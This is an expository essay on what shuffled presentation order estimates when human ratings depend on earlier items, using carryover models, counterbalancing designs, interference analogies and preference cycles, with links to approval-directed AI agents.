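# What randomized presentation order estimates about human approval

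## Approval functions, histories and the practice of shuffling

Randomizing presentation order means showing every rater the same items in a random order. Pollsters, experimental psychologists and people who label data for AI systems all do this because a rating can depend on what the rater saw just before. The researcher averages the ratings of each item and usually interprets the average as the judgment people would give if order made no difference. Whether this interpretation is correct, even for a single rater, depends on what a person's judgment of an item is.

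Suppose Marta scores grant proposals from 0 to 10. She reads a plan for a village library after two sloppy applications and gives it a 7. If she had read it just after the best application of the year, she would have given it a 5. She would have read it carefully in either case, and she would defend either score. Her approval of the library plan could be, among other things, 7, 5, the average of the two, or the score she would give if it were the only proposal she read.

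Real raters' judgments can depend on what they judged just before. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) describes annotators rating texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator later said that a run of subjective texts may have led them to look for signs of objectivity and score the next texts lower than they otherwise would have. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) provides much firmer evidence than this one recollection. It covers about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 at a consulting company, where candidates were scheduled in near-random order. Candidates who came right after someone with a yes vote were about 15% less likely to get a yes in the grant interviews, and about 40% less likely at the company.

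### The approval-directed agent

An approval function is a rule that gives, for each item or action, the rating a particular person would give it. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses this idea in a proposal for building safe AI. It describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not actually rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. Christiano hoped that if Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would only do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its users.

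Christiano also has the program estimate how good Hugh would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program then chooses the action with the highest rating. The wording doesn't specify which actions Hugh has already rated. A separate imaginary Hugh might rate each action without having seen the others, or one Hugh might rate them all in order, so that he has already judged nine when he reaches the tenth.

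The essay comes closest to the issue in a late passage on reflection. Christiano worries that very long thought might change Hugh's priorities, and suggests asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk "under completely normal conditions". This addresses how long Hugh reflects but doesn't specify what he saw earlier that morning, which may well include other proposals, some very good and some very bad.

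About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano used V(*a*) for the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection. He added that a formal definition of V needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", and he considers defining "upon reflection" a tricky philosophical problem. What the rater has already seen matters for both definitions. The same operator may rate an action differently after forty reviews than at nine in the morning, and reflecting on an action means going through other thoughts and comparisons before judging it.

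In Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, the system carries out 99% of its actions without review. In the remaining 1%, a second learning algorithm may challenge the proposed action. The operator scores only the challenged actions, with help from AI assistants, and so would spend the day on disputes. Christiano does not specify the order of the reviews or how a day of disputes might affect the next score.

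Later work has kept the same form. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents its training method as a formal version of Christiano's idea. The method rewards an agent one step at a time, based partly on an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The paper writes this approval as a function of the agent's state *s* and action *a*. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) learns approval from examples of time step, state and action, but the time step counts the agent's steps, not what the overseer has looked at. One could include the overseer's memory in *s*. Leaving it out matters little in these experiments, because programs supply the approval, but it would matter if Marta were the overseer.

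### What a history can change

A rater's *history* is the ordered list of everything they have seen and answered before the present item. The rating they give item *x* after history *h* is a *history-conditioned judgment*, written f(*x*, *h*). If Marta gives proposal A a 7 and proposal C a 4 before rating B, her history is (A, 7), (C, 4). When the scores don't need to be shown, her rating of B can be written f(B, AC), and f(B, ∅) is her rating of B when B comes first. If the task is to choose between two items, *x* stands for the pair and f for the choice. If Marta's answers vary even after identical histories, f can stand for her average rating, or for the share of times she picks one item over the other.

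If f(*x*, *h*) were the same for every *h*, Marta would have a *history-free judgment* of *x*, a single rating that holds whatever came before, and f(*x*) would be sufficient notation. Anyone who writes an approval function without *h* either assumes this or leaves the history unspecified.

A history has a length, it contains particular items, and it contains the rater's own answers. Each can move the next rating.

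Length matters because raters tire, gain practice and settle into a way of using the scale. These are effects of position, and they would occur whichever items came first. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives an example of drift, a slow change in a rater. Two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's rose, for the same category of recent papers, from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. That annotator's rate stayed flat within each batch, and the two batches were labeled on different days, so gradual tiredness is a poor explanation for the increase.

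*Carryover* is the effect of an earlier item on the judgment of a later one, and it depends on which item came earlier. Pew Research Center distinguishes contrast effects, in which the order makes two answers differ more, from assimilation effects, in which it makes them more alike. The German interviews show a contrast effect that position alone could not produce. When the previous candidate was one standard deviation better, the current candidate's assessment fell by 25% to 45% as much as it would have if the current candidate had been one standard deviation worse. The immediately preceding candidate also had about three times the influence of the average other candidate in the sequence, and even more when the two were similar in gender or field of study.

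The rater's *own earlier answers* can work in two directions. A rater may take the last score as an anchor and adjust from it too little. Or, after three noes in a row, a yes may seem due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both in ratings by online workers. They fitted a model in which

rating = b₀ + b₁ × (previous rating) + b₂ × (expert rating) + noise.

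If workers attend only to the item in front of them, b₁ should be zero. It was negative in two tasks that each had two possible answers (whether one sentence follows from another, and which of two events happened first) and positive in a task where workers scored translations on a 100-point scale. Among the good workers on the translation task, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, probably because they were still learning the scale early on. So position can change how strongly the previous answer affects the current one, and the three kinds of effect need not be additive.

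Carryover from earlier items is hard to distinguish from the effect of a rater's own earlier answers, because low scores usually go to weak items. Mathur and colleagues accept that a negative b₁ fits contrast and the gambler's fallacy equally well. Radbruch and Schiprowski made more progress in separating the two by using two other evaluators' ratings to measure the previous candidate's quality. They argue that a simple gambler's fallacy does not fit their results, including the stronger effect of similar candidates, though a more elaborate version might explain part of the data.

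### Ways of arranging the order

An *order scheme* is the probability distribution that the order of presentation comes from. Many schemes aim at *counterbalancing*, which means arranging the orders so that each item appears equally often in each position. With three items, A, B and C, the common schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Orders in use | What a rater may have seen before B |
|---|---|---|
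| Full random permutation | ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA | nothing; A; C; A then C; C then A |
| Latin square | ABC, BCA, CAB | nothing; A; C then A |
| Williams design | the same six as full permutation, in equal numbers | nothing; A; C; A then C; C then A |
| Fresh raters | A alone, B alone, C alone | nothing |

*Full random permutation* gives each rater one of the six orders with equal probability. It is easy to program and treats all items alike, but the number of orders grows fast as items are added. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, so any real study uses a tiny sample of them.

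A *Latin square* for three items needs only three orders, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. As Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains, each item occurs once in every order and once in every position, so fatigue and practice affect all three equally. Carryover is not balanced, because B comes directly after A in two of these orders and never directly after C. If A is an exceptionally impressive proposal, raters in those two orders judge B just after seeing it.

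A *Williams design* fixes this by having each item directly follow each other item equally often. E. J. Williams developed it for experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed that for *n* treatments, *n* orders are enough when *n* is even and 2*n* when *n* is odd. Three items therefore need all six possible orders, the same as full permutation. Four items need only four of the 24 possible orders, such as ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA, in which every letter directly follows every other letter exactly once.

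This design needs fewer orders than full permutation because it balances only the immediate predecessor. Item D follows four different histories (nothing; B; C then A; A, B and C), whereas full permutation allows sixteen. Penn State defends the usual practice of ignoring longer histories on the grounds that older carryover is generally negligible when the most recent carryover is, and that designs to deal with it are cumbersome. Its course material also notes that waiting between treatments lets the earlier one wear off. Breaks may similarly reduce carryover between ratings, since Radbruch and Schiprowski found a weaker link between successive votes when the interviews were further apart.

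Williams wanted balance in order to estimate the residual effect of each treatment and adjust the results for it. A researcher who balances the orders but takes a plain average omits the adjustment.

In a *fresh-rater design*, each person judges one item, or one pair, and stops. If the items are judged singly, a third of the raters see only A, a third only B, and a third only C. Every rater's history within the study is empty, although people are still influenced by what they read beforehand. This version needs three times as many people for the same number of ratings, and nobody sees two of the proposals side by side.

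### Why researchers expect order effects to cancel

The usual argument treats a rating as the sum of the person's real judgment and a disturbance from the order. If each rater gets an independent random order, the disturbance will sometimes raise an item's score and sometimes lower it, with no item favored in advance, so it should average out over many raters. *Counterbalancing in the Design of Experiments*, a set of teaching notes, recommends independent random orders as the simplest way to handle the problem. Mathur and colleagues state the reasoning most clearly. When no two workers see the same sequence, they argue, the effects become "independent noise sources", and aggregate results over several workers stay unbiased.

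The recommendation to shuffle separately for each worker was well founded. In the crowdsourced work studied, the common practice was to shuffle once and show every worker the same order. Extra workers help very little under this practice. Translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a good one when a single worker rated them, and still 0.12 below with fifteen workers. With separate shuffles, a translation no longer follows the same neighbor for every worker.

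*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* gives a more modest version of the argument. Because the items come in random order, drift shifts the rate of "annoying" labels for all groups of papers alike. It therefore affects comparisons between groups less than the absolute rates, which may still include order effects.

The stronger version calls the estimate "unbiased", which requires a true value to compare it with. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, an expert answer exists and the workers' average can differ from it. For the translations, Mathur and colleagues had no expert answer and used the average of at least fifteen workers, all of whom had seen the same order. The problem is worse for approval because there may be no true value to estimate. If Marta gives the library plan a 7 after one history and a 5 after another, the two scores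 are noisy measurements of a 6 only if she has an underlying approval of 6 that doesn't depend on the history. This would require evidence that her f(*x*, *h*) consists of a fixed f(*x*) plus disturbances that average to zero, and shuffling the proposals does not provide it.

On the rival account, the *estimand* of a shuffled average, meaning the quantity the procedure estimates when the sample is large, is a *mixture*. This is a weighted average of the judgments people make after different histories, with weights set by the order scheme. Two teams could then question the same population, one with a Latin square and one with fresh raters, make no mistakes, and still get different answers however many people they asked. On this account, such averages can also form a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if the judgments after each history are *coherent*, meaning that they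 rank the items without a cycle.

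## Theory: shuffling estimates a weighted average over histories

Suppose a computer draws a separate order for each rater from an order scheme p, and the raters all score the same items. When a rater, Marta, reaches item *x*, she has some history *h* and gives *x* the score f(*x*, *h*). The researcher records that score but can't observe the one Marta would have given after another history, because she can read *x* for the first time only once.

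Statisticians call such hypothetical scores potential outcomes. They use nearly the same notation for crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in turn. In *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, Jiang and Ding (2025) let a patient's outcome depend on all the treatments so far and their order, and assume that later treatments don't affect it. For ratings, the assumption fails if Marta leafs through the whole pile before she starts scoring, because her first score then depends on proposals that come later in her order.

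### From one score to the average

Four steps lead from a single score to the mean rating of *x*.

1. Rater *i* gives *x* the score fᵢ(*x*, *h*), where *h* is the history that her order happens to produce.
2. Her order could have been different. The scheme puts history *h* before *x* with probability p(*h* | *x*), so her expected score is Σₕ p(*h* | *x*) fᵢ(*x*, *h*).
3. The computer draws orders without regard to who the raters are, so the weights p(*h* | *x*) are the same for everyone. Averaging over raters therefore only replaces fᵢ(*x*, *h*) with f(*x*, *h*), which from here on means the raters' average score for *x* after history *h*.
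4. As the number of raters grows, the observed mean approaches

M(*x*) = Σₕ p(*h* | *x*) f(*x*, *h*).

The shuffled average estimates M(*x*), a weighted average of the judgments of *x* made after different histories. The computer randomizes the order of the items but not the rater's earlier answers. If Marta is generous, she will have given some high scores before she reaches *x*. The history *h* in the formula therefore lists only the earlier items, and f includes any influence of the scores she gave them.

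With three items, the weights for item B are as follows:

| What came before B | Full random permutation | Latin square ABC, BCA, CAB | Fresh raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then C | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, then A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

If f(B, *h*) varies with *h*, the three schemes generally have three different estimands.

With ten items in random order, each item can follow 986,410 different histories, and a real study sees only a few of them. Those few are a random sample from the scheme, so the mean is still unbiased, but nobody can look up f(*x*, *h*) for a particular long history in the data.

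Randomization justifies step 3. If raters chose their own order, the strict ones might start with the longest proposal, and the scores given after that proposal would be low partly because strict people gave them. With a random order, strict and generous raters are equally likely to get any given history. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, formally assume that the sequence a participant gets is independent of the participant's characteristics and potential outcomes. They list the absence of carryover as a separate assumption, and note that randomizing guarantees independence even when there is carryover.

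Shuffling therefore lets a researcher make causal claims about order. If B scores higher on average right after A than right after C, the difference in history caused it. But every score still comes after some history, and shuffling does not turn f(B, A) into a history-free f(B). Brooks makes the same point about psychology experiments in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*. Counterbalancing leaves carryover effects in place and only ensures that the different effects count equally in each condition's average.

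### Two items and a reversed ranking

Let A be a glossy plan for a concert hall and B a plain plan with a careful budget. Raters who read A first give it a 6. Raters who have just read B notice that A has no budget and give it a 2. B gets a 5 in either order.

| | Read first | Read second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |

If a share *q* of the raters reads A first, the mean for A is 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*, and the mean for B is 5. A ranks above B only if 2 + 4*q* > 5, which requires *q* > 3/4. An even shuffle has *q* = 1/2 and gives A a mean of 4, so B ranks higher, 5 to 4, even though A is ahead 6 to 5 on first impressions. Adding raters would not put A ahead, because 4 and 5 are the exact large-sample values.

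The shuffle may still have the ranking right. Someone could argue that raters who have read B know what a proper budget looks like, so their score of 2 for A is better informed. On that view, the shuffle ranks A and B correctly but understates B's lead, which is 3 points among informed raters and 1 point in the averages. If first impressions are what matters, the shuffle has the wrong sign. Choosing between these views means choosing an estimand, and the averages give no basis for that choice. In any case, none of the raters in the example would give A a 4.

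The result agrees with a standard formula for crossover trials with two treatments and two orders. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, shows that the usual estimate of the difference between A and B has expected value τ − λ/2, where τ is the direct difference and λ is the carryover from A minus the carryover from B. In the example, τ = 6 − 5 = 1. A has no effect on what follows and B lowers it by 4 points, so λ = 0 − (−4) = 4, and the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1. The estimate is unbiased only if the two carryovers are equal.

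Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, prove that the pooled estimate is also a weighted average of the difference in the first period and the difference in the second. For the two plans these are 6 − 5 = +1 and 2 − 5 = −3, which average to −1. The first-period data alone amount to a fresh-rater design, so anyone who has run an even shuffle already has data from one, though with only half the ratings.

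Unequal carryover can also exaggerate a real difference. Ho and Min imagine a trial that tests an opioid painkiller against a placebo in both orders. Patients who take the opioid first go into withdrawal during their placebo period, and the trial records their pain as a placebo result. In the story, the regulator concludes that the drug makes pain worse. By Ho and Min's own formula, though, the drug should look better than it is, because the second period compares patients on the drug with patients in withdrawal.

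Two orders also can't show why A falls from 6 to 2. Reading B first may have lowered A, or A may do badly whenever it comes second, whatever precedes it. As Koner explains, two items in two orders yield only four averages, which is too few to separate carryover from a position effect that differs between the items. Separating them requires more items or more orders.

### An item that never follows itself

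With three items, a shuffle can create differences where there are none. Say that every item scores 5, plus 3 if it comes directly after A. Perhaps A is so badly written that whatever comes next is a relief. The means are:

| Order scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full random permutation | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Latin square ABC, BCA, CAB | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Fresh raters never see anything after A, so all three items get a 5. Under full permutation, B comes directly after A in two of the six orders (ABC and CAB), so the bonus adds 1 point to its rating on average. C also gains 1 point, because it comes directly after A in ACB and BAC. In the Latin square, B comes directly after A in two of the three orders and gains 2 points on average, while C never does and gains nothing.

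*Counterbalancing (2 of 2)*, a page of a statistics textbook, recommends this Latin square and says that it keeps conditions and order of presentation from being confounded. That is true of position, but the page refers readers elsewhere for carryover effects. The mirror-image square, ACB, CBA, BAC, balances positions equally well but gives means of 5, 5 and 7, so two researchers who chose different squares could rank B and C in opposite orders.

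Full permutation treats B and C alike but is still unfair to A. Every other item sometimes benefits from following A, but A can't, because a permutation shows each item once. The size of the disadvantage depends on how long the carryover lasts. If only the next item benefits, each rival of A gains 3/*n* points on average in a list of *n* items, so with ten items A is 0.3 points behind. If A lifts every item later in the session, each rival benefits in half of the orders and gains 1.5 points on average, however long the list is.

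Simple contrast effects distort the means less. Suppose each score moves away from the previous item by a share *c* of that item's distance from the average. A strong item then lowers the score of whichever item comes next, but never its own. Under the permutation weights, the shuffled means keep the right ranking, and every difference between them grows by a factor of 1 + *c*/*n*. With *c* = 0.2 and ten items, the differences grow by 2%. If scores move toward the previous item instead, the differences shrink by the same proportion. Koner describes something like this in product surveys, where an intensely disliked product tends to lower the rating of the next one and the effect fades as the person continues.

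The repair is to let items follow themselves. Brooks gives a general method. Draw a dot for each item and an arrow from every dot to every dot, including a loop from each dot back to itself. A route that uses each arrow exactly once gives a sequence in which each item directly follows each item, itself included, exactly once. For three items, one such sequence is

A A B C C B B A C A.

The first A has no predecessor, so it doesn't count. Under the rule in the example, the other nine places score 8, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 5. Each item has one 8 and two 5s, so all three means are 6 and the false differences disappear. The means are still 1 point above what fresh raters would give.

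Theobald, in *DesignSequence*, traces designs of this kind to a 1956 paper by D. J. Finney and A. D. Outhwaite on bioassay, which measures a substance's strength by its effect on living things. Jiang and Ding analyze a version with two items and two periods that randomly assigns people to AA, AB, BA or BB.

Whether the repair works for ratings depends on what happens when someone sees the same item twice in a row. The calculation above assumed that A raises the rating of a second A as much as it raises the rating of B. Koner warns that a treatment's carryover onto itself may differ from its carryover onto others. For ratings the difference could be large, because if Marta sees the library plan again right after scoring it 7, she will probably recognize it and write 7 again. This is less of a problem with tones and flashes of light. Brooks accepts that a questionnaire usually asks each question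 once, and suggests using several questions that measure the same thing, but the differences between those questions would then be mixed up with the carryover.

Balancing longer carryover requires longer sequences. When people label the loudness of tones, their answers tend to shift toward the tone just before and away from earlier ones, in some experiments from as many as five tones back. To balance the two preceding items instead of one, Brooks's method needs 29 trials for three items and 1,002 for ten. Some effects also don't wear off. Brooks imagines an experiment with letters hidden in the gaps between blocks, where one condition shows the letters plainly. After seeing that condition once, participants may look for letters in all the others, and no ordering can undo this.

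### When the order effects do cancel

The shuffled mean of an item equals its first-impression score plus an average shift,

s(*x*) = Σₕ p(*h* | *x*) [f(*x*, *h*) − f(*x*, ∅)].

The difference between two shuffled means is therefore the difference in first impressions plus s(A) − s(B). It equals the difference in first impressions if and only if the average shift is the same for both items. For the concert hall and the budgeted plan, the shifts were −2 and 0. In the three-item example under full permutation, they were 0, 1 and 1.

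The shifts must be equal in one important case. Suppose the effect of a history depends only on its length *k* and adds the same amount to every item, so that f(*x*, *h*) = g(*x*) + d(*k*). If the scheme also puts each item equally often in each position, every item's mean is g(*x*) plus the average of d over the positions. That average cancels when two items are compared, so the shuffle recovers g(A) − g(B). This difference can rightly be called history-free because it is the same at every position in the session.

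Order effects still shift the level of the scores. Suppose raters grow one point harsher with each item they read, and three proposals would get 8, 6 and 5 from someone reading them first. A shuffle or a Latin square gives them average scores of 7, 5 and 4. The ranking and the gaps are correct, but approval often depends on a threshold. If the foundation funds everything that scores at least 6, the second proposal loses a grant it would have won if read first.

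Each part of the condition matters. The three-item example violated the requirement that only position counts. Equal addition fails whenever tiredness hurts some items more than others, as it might if a subtle proposal needs an alert reader and an obvious one doesn't. It also fails near the ends of a scale, since a proposal with a 9 out of 10 can't gain 3 points. Positions must also be balanced. If two proposals would both get a 6 when read first and both lose 2 points when read second, but 80% of raters read A first, A averages 5.6 and B averages 4.4. Shi and Ye's estimator avoids this imbalance by averaging within each order, then weighting the two orders equally.

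Carryover between particular items can also cancel if it is symmetric. For a trial with two treatments, A and B, Ho and Min require the average carryover from A to B to equal that from B to A, and the time trend to be the same for both treatments. They stress that researchers generally can't verify this symmetry in advance, and it fails in some of the experiments on moral and legal judgment described later.

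It is hard to check for carryover afterward. One two-stage procedure tests for carryover and uses all the data only if the test finds none. Koner reviews this procedure's poor record in crossover trials. The test compares different groups of people, so it often misses real carryover. Simulations published in 1989 found that the whole procedure gives false positives more often than its nominal rate, even when there is no carryover. Ho and Min suggest comparing the first-period difference with the second-period difference, which in the two-item example would have been +1 against −3. They treat this comparison only as a warning sign, because chance can separate the two figures and offsetting errors can bring them together. With thousands of raters, chance is a smaller worry, but offsetting errors remain possible.

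### The parallel with interference between people

Vaccine trials have a similar difficulty. If vaccinating one person also protects a housemate, the housemate's outcome depends on both people's treatments. Statisticians call this interference. The vaccine's effect on the housemate then has no single value, because it may depend on who else got the vaccine.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2019), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, deal with this by averaging. Write yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) for person *i*'s outcome with treatment and yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ) for the outcome without it, where Z₋ᵢ is everybody else's treatment as the experimental design draws it. Their *expected average treatment effect* is the average over people of

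E[yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) − yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ)].

It changes one person's treatment, holds everyone else's fixed, and averages the result over all the assignments that the design could produce. They contrast it with the *average distributional shift effect*, which is the average over people of

E[yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) | Zᵢ = 1] − E[yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ) | Zᵢ = 0].

Here each term averages only over assignments in which person *i* received that term's treatment. If the design links people's treatments, the two terms average over different distributions of other people's treatments.

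For instance, suppose that exactly one person in each pair of housemates is vaccinated, and that the vaccine doesn't protect the person who gets it but makes them less contagious. Anyone with a vaccinated housemate has a 10% risk of infection, and anyone else has a 30% risk. Every vaccinated person has an unvaccinated housemate and vice versa, so 30% of vaccinated people and 10% of unvaccinated people are infected. The distributional shift effect is +20 percentage points, although nobody's vaccination changed their own risk. The expected average treatment effect is zero, because it compares vaccination with no vaccination while holding the housemate's vaccination status fixed.

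Epidemiologists have found that this is a practical danger. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) proves that when a disease is contagious, what epidemiologists call the direct effect can have the wrong sign under a widely recommended way of randomizing. *Identification of causal intervention effects under contagion* (2019) simulates pairs in which exactly one person gets the vaccine. In one setting, the estimated direct effects on infection were +0.06 and +0.08, so the vaccine appeared harmful although it reduced susceptibility. In another setting, the sign was correct.

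Sävje and colleagues give an even more extreme example. Everyone's outcome equals the number of people treated, and the design always treats the same number. Treating one more person would raise that person's outcome by 1, so the expected average treatment effect is 1. But the experiment estimates 0, because this design can only treat one person by leaving out another, so all the outcomes are identical.

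Applying these definitions to rating sequences is an analogy. A place in Marta's session takes the role of the person, the item shown there takes the role of that person's treatment, and the earlier items take the role of other people's treatments. A comparison of A with B after the *same* histories is

Σₕ p(*h*) [f(A, *h*) − f(B, *h*)],

where p(*h*) gives both items the same weights. This corresponds to the expected average treatment effect. The difference between two shuffled means is

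Σₕ p(*h* | A) f(A, *h*) − Σₕ p(*h* | B) f(B, *h*),

which corresponds to the distributional shift effect. In the three-item example, any two items get the same score after the same history, so the first comparison is zero for every pair. Full permutation still puts A one point below B, because B's histories can include A and A's can't. Sequences in which items follow themselves fix the example by giving all the items the same mix of immediate predecessors.

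Other work narrows the gap between the two settings. *Degree of Interference* (Ohnishi, Karmakar and Sabbaghi, 2023) extends the expected average treatment effect to more than two treatments, which is necessary for any list of three or more items. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) lets a unit's outcome depend on its own sequence of past treatments and defines weighted averages of effects over such sequences. The history therefore belongs to a single unit, as it does with a rater. One remaining mismatch is that Sävje and colleagues assume every combination of treatments has a well-defined outcome, even those the design never uses. For ratings, this would include impossible cases, such as Marta reading the library plan for the first time just after she has read it.

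A shuffled average may still estimate something useful even if judgments always depend on history. Sävje and colleagues make a similar case about experiments. They quote a textbook in which Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin write that causal inference is "generally impossible without no-interference assumptions", and they argue that this view severely exaggerates the problem.

Their average has a single value once the people and the design are fixed, and it equals the ordinary average effect when there is no interference. Likewise, M(*x*) exists whether or not history matters, and it equals the history-free judgment if there is one. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) distinguishes between using a simplified description of what happened to someone to define a quantity of interest and assuming that the description contains everything that affected the outcome. "Item B,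 averaged over what came before" can therefore be a legitimate quantity without the assumption that nothing before B mattered.

Sävje and colleagues show that standard estimators approach the expected average treatment effect in large samples, even when no one knows who affects whom, provided that interference is limited and a person's treatment doesn't depend too strongly on the other treatments that affect them. If only the second condition fails, the estimators approach the distributional shift effect instead. In a rating study with independent orders, an item's influence stays within one rater's session, so the first condition is easy to satisfy. The second fails because showing A now rules out having shown it earlier. The difference between shuffled means therefore approaches the analogue of the distributional shift effect as raters are added.

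Similar designs have similar averages. Sävje and colleagues bound the gap between two designs' expected average treatment effects by how far apart the designs are, and the bound is tighter when each person affects few others. In a simple version for ratings, if history can move an item's score by at most *r* points, and two schemes differ in a share δ of the weight they give to the histories before it, the two means differ by at most *r*δ. In the three-item example, *r* is 3. For item B, full permutation and the Latin square differ in a third of the weight, so their means can differ by at most 1 point. The means are 6 and 7, so the gap equals the bound. If two schemes differed in only 5% of the weight, their means could differ by at most 0.15 points.

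This is useful to a foundation whose reviewers will read forty proposals in random order, if people in the study also read about forty in random order. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know what a reader would think of the library plan alone. In a forty-item shuffle, only one rating in forty comes first, so δ is 39/40 and the bound is almost uninformative.

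## Theory: how coherent judgments can average into a cycle

A weighted average over histories can reverse a ranking, as it did with the concert hall and the budgeted plan, or leave no ranking at all. Suppose Marta chooses between two proposals at a time instead of scoring them. Her choices may be coherent after any one history, while the researcher's averages form a cycle. The maximum strength of such a cycle depends on whether every pair gets the same mixture of histories.

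### One mixture for every pair

Three proposals differ in cost, in how many people they would reach and in how long their results would last.

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Reach | B | C | A |
| Durability | C | A | B |

Before each comparison, Marta reads a warm-up proposal that isn't one of the three. It is far too expensive, useful to only a dozen people, or too flimsy to last a year. She then judges the pair by whichever fault she has just seen. Her ranking is A-B-C after the expensive warm-up, B-C-A after the narrow one and C-A-B after the flimsy one.

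Let the order scheme give these three histories the weights *u*, *v* and *w*, which add up to 1. The shares of her choices are then:

- A over B after the expensive and flimsy warm-ups: *u* + *w* = 1 − *v*
- B over C after the expensive and narrow warm-ups: *u* + *v* = 1 − *w*
- C over A after the narrow and flimsy warm-ups: *v* + *w* = 1 − *u*

All three shares exceed one half exactly when every weight is below one half, and the majority choices then form a cycle. The opposite cycle would require all three weights to be above one half, which is impossible. If one weight is above one half, the majority choices follow the ranking that goes with that history.

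| Weights *u*, *v*, *w* | A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 60% | cycle |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 40% | A-B-C |

Marta has the same three rankings in both rows. But one research team would report that her preferences go in a circle, and another that happened to use more of the expensive warm-ups would report a clear ranking.

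In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet described the same arithmetic for elections. If three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, even though every voter's own ranking is consistent. Marta's case is Condorcet's paradox within one person, with histories in place of voters.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an everyday example in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Jim, a student, repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always picks the closer place. On any given day, she ranks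 the three places by distance.

### How strong the cycle can be

Marta's three shares add up to (1 − *v*) + (1 − *w*) + (1 − *u*) = 2, whatever the weights. Other rankings can only lower the total. Any ranking of three items agrees with at least one of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", and with at most two, because agreeing with all three would be a circle. An average over rankings therefore satisfies

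1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the *triangle inequality* for choice shares. It implies that at least one step of a three-item cycle has a winning share of two-thirds or less. Longer cycles can have larger winning shares at every step. A ranking of ten items can agree with nine of the ten steps in a cycle, so a mixture of ten rankings can produce a cycle in which every item beats the next one 90% of the time.

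Having a cycle is different from breaking the triangle inequality. Suppose Jim considers switching to another advisor, who picks A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90% and A over C in 70%. These majorities form the ranking A-B-C, with no cycle. But the advisor picks C over A in the other 30% of cases, so the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.1, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. If the first two percentages reflected how often Jim was closer to one option than the other, he would have to be closer to A than to C in at least 80% of cases. This advisor therefore doesn't fit a mixture of rankings, although the advisor with the cycle does.

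Economists and psychologists use the same idea in *random utility models*, where each option's value to a person varies between occasions and the person picks the option with the higher value at the time. If ties never occur, the values on any one occasion rank the options. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak with showing in 1960 that a random utility model of pair choices is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision maker who is unsure of her preferences and samples one ranking each time someone asks her a question, whereas in Marta's case the order scheme determines which ranking is sampled.

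The choice shares that mixtures of rankings can produce form a geometric solid called the *linear ordering polytope*. For three items, the three shares are the coordinates of a point in a cube. At each of the cube's eight corners, every share is 0 or 1. Six corners represent the possible rankings, and the other two represent the possible cycles. Mixtures of rankings fill the space between the six ranking corners, which is the cube with the two cycle corners cut off. The cuts are the two limits in the triangle inequality, and they leave two-thirds of the cube's volume.

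For four or five items, checking the triangle inequality for every set of three is enough. Larger sets need further conditions. Doignon and Rexhep report that the solid has 40 flat faces for five items, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488,602,996 for eight. A computer can avoid listing the faces by searching directly for weights on the rankings that reproduce the observed shares.

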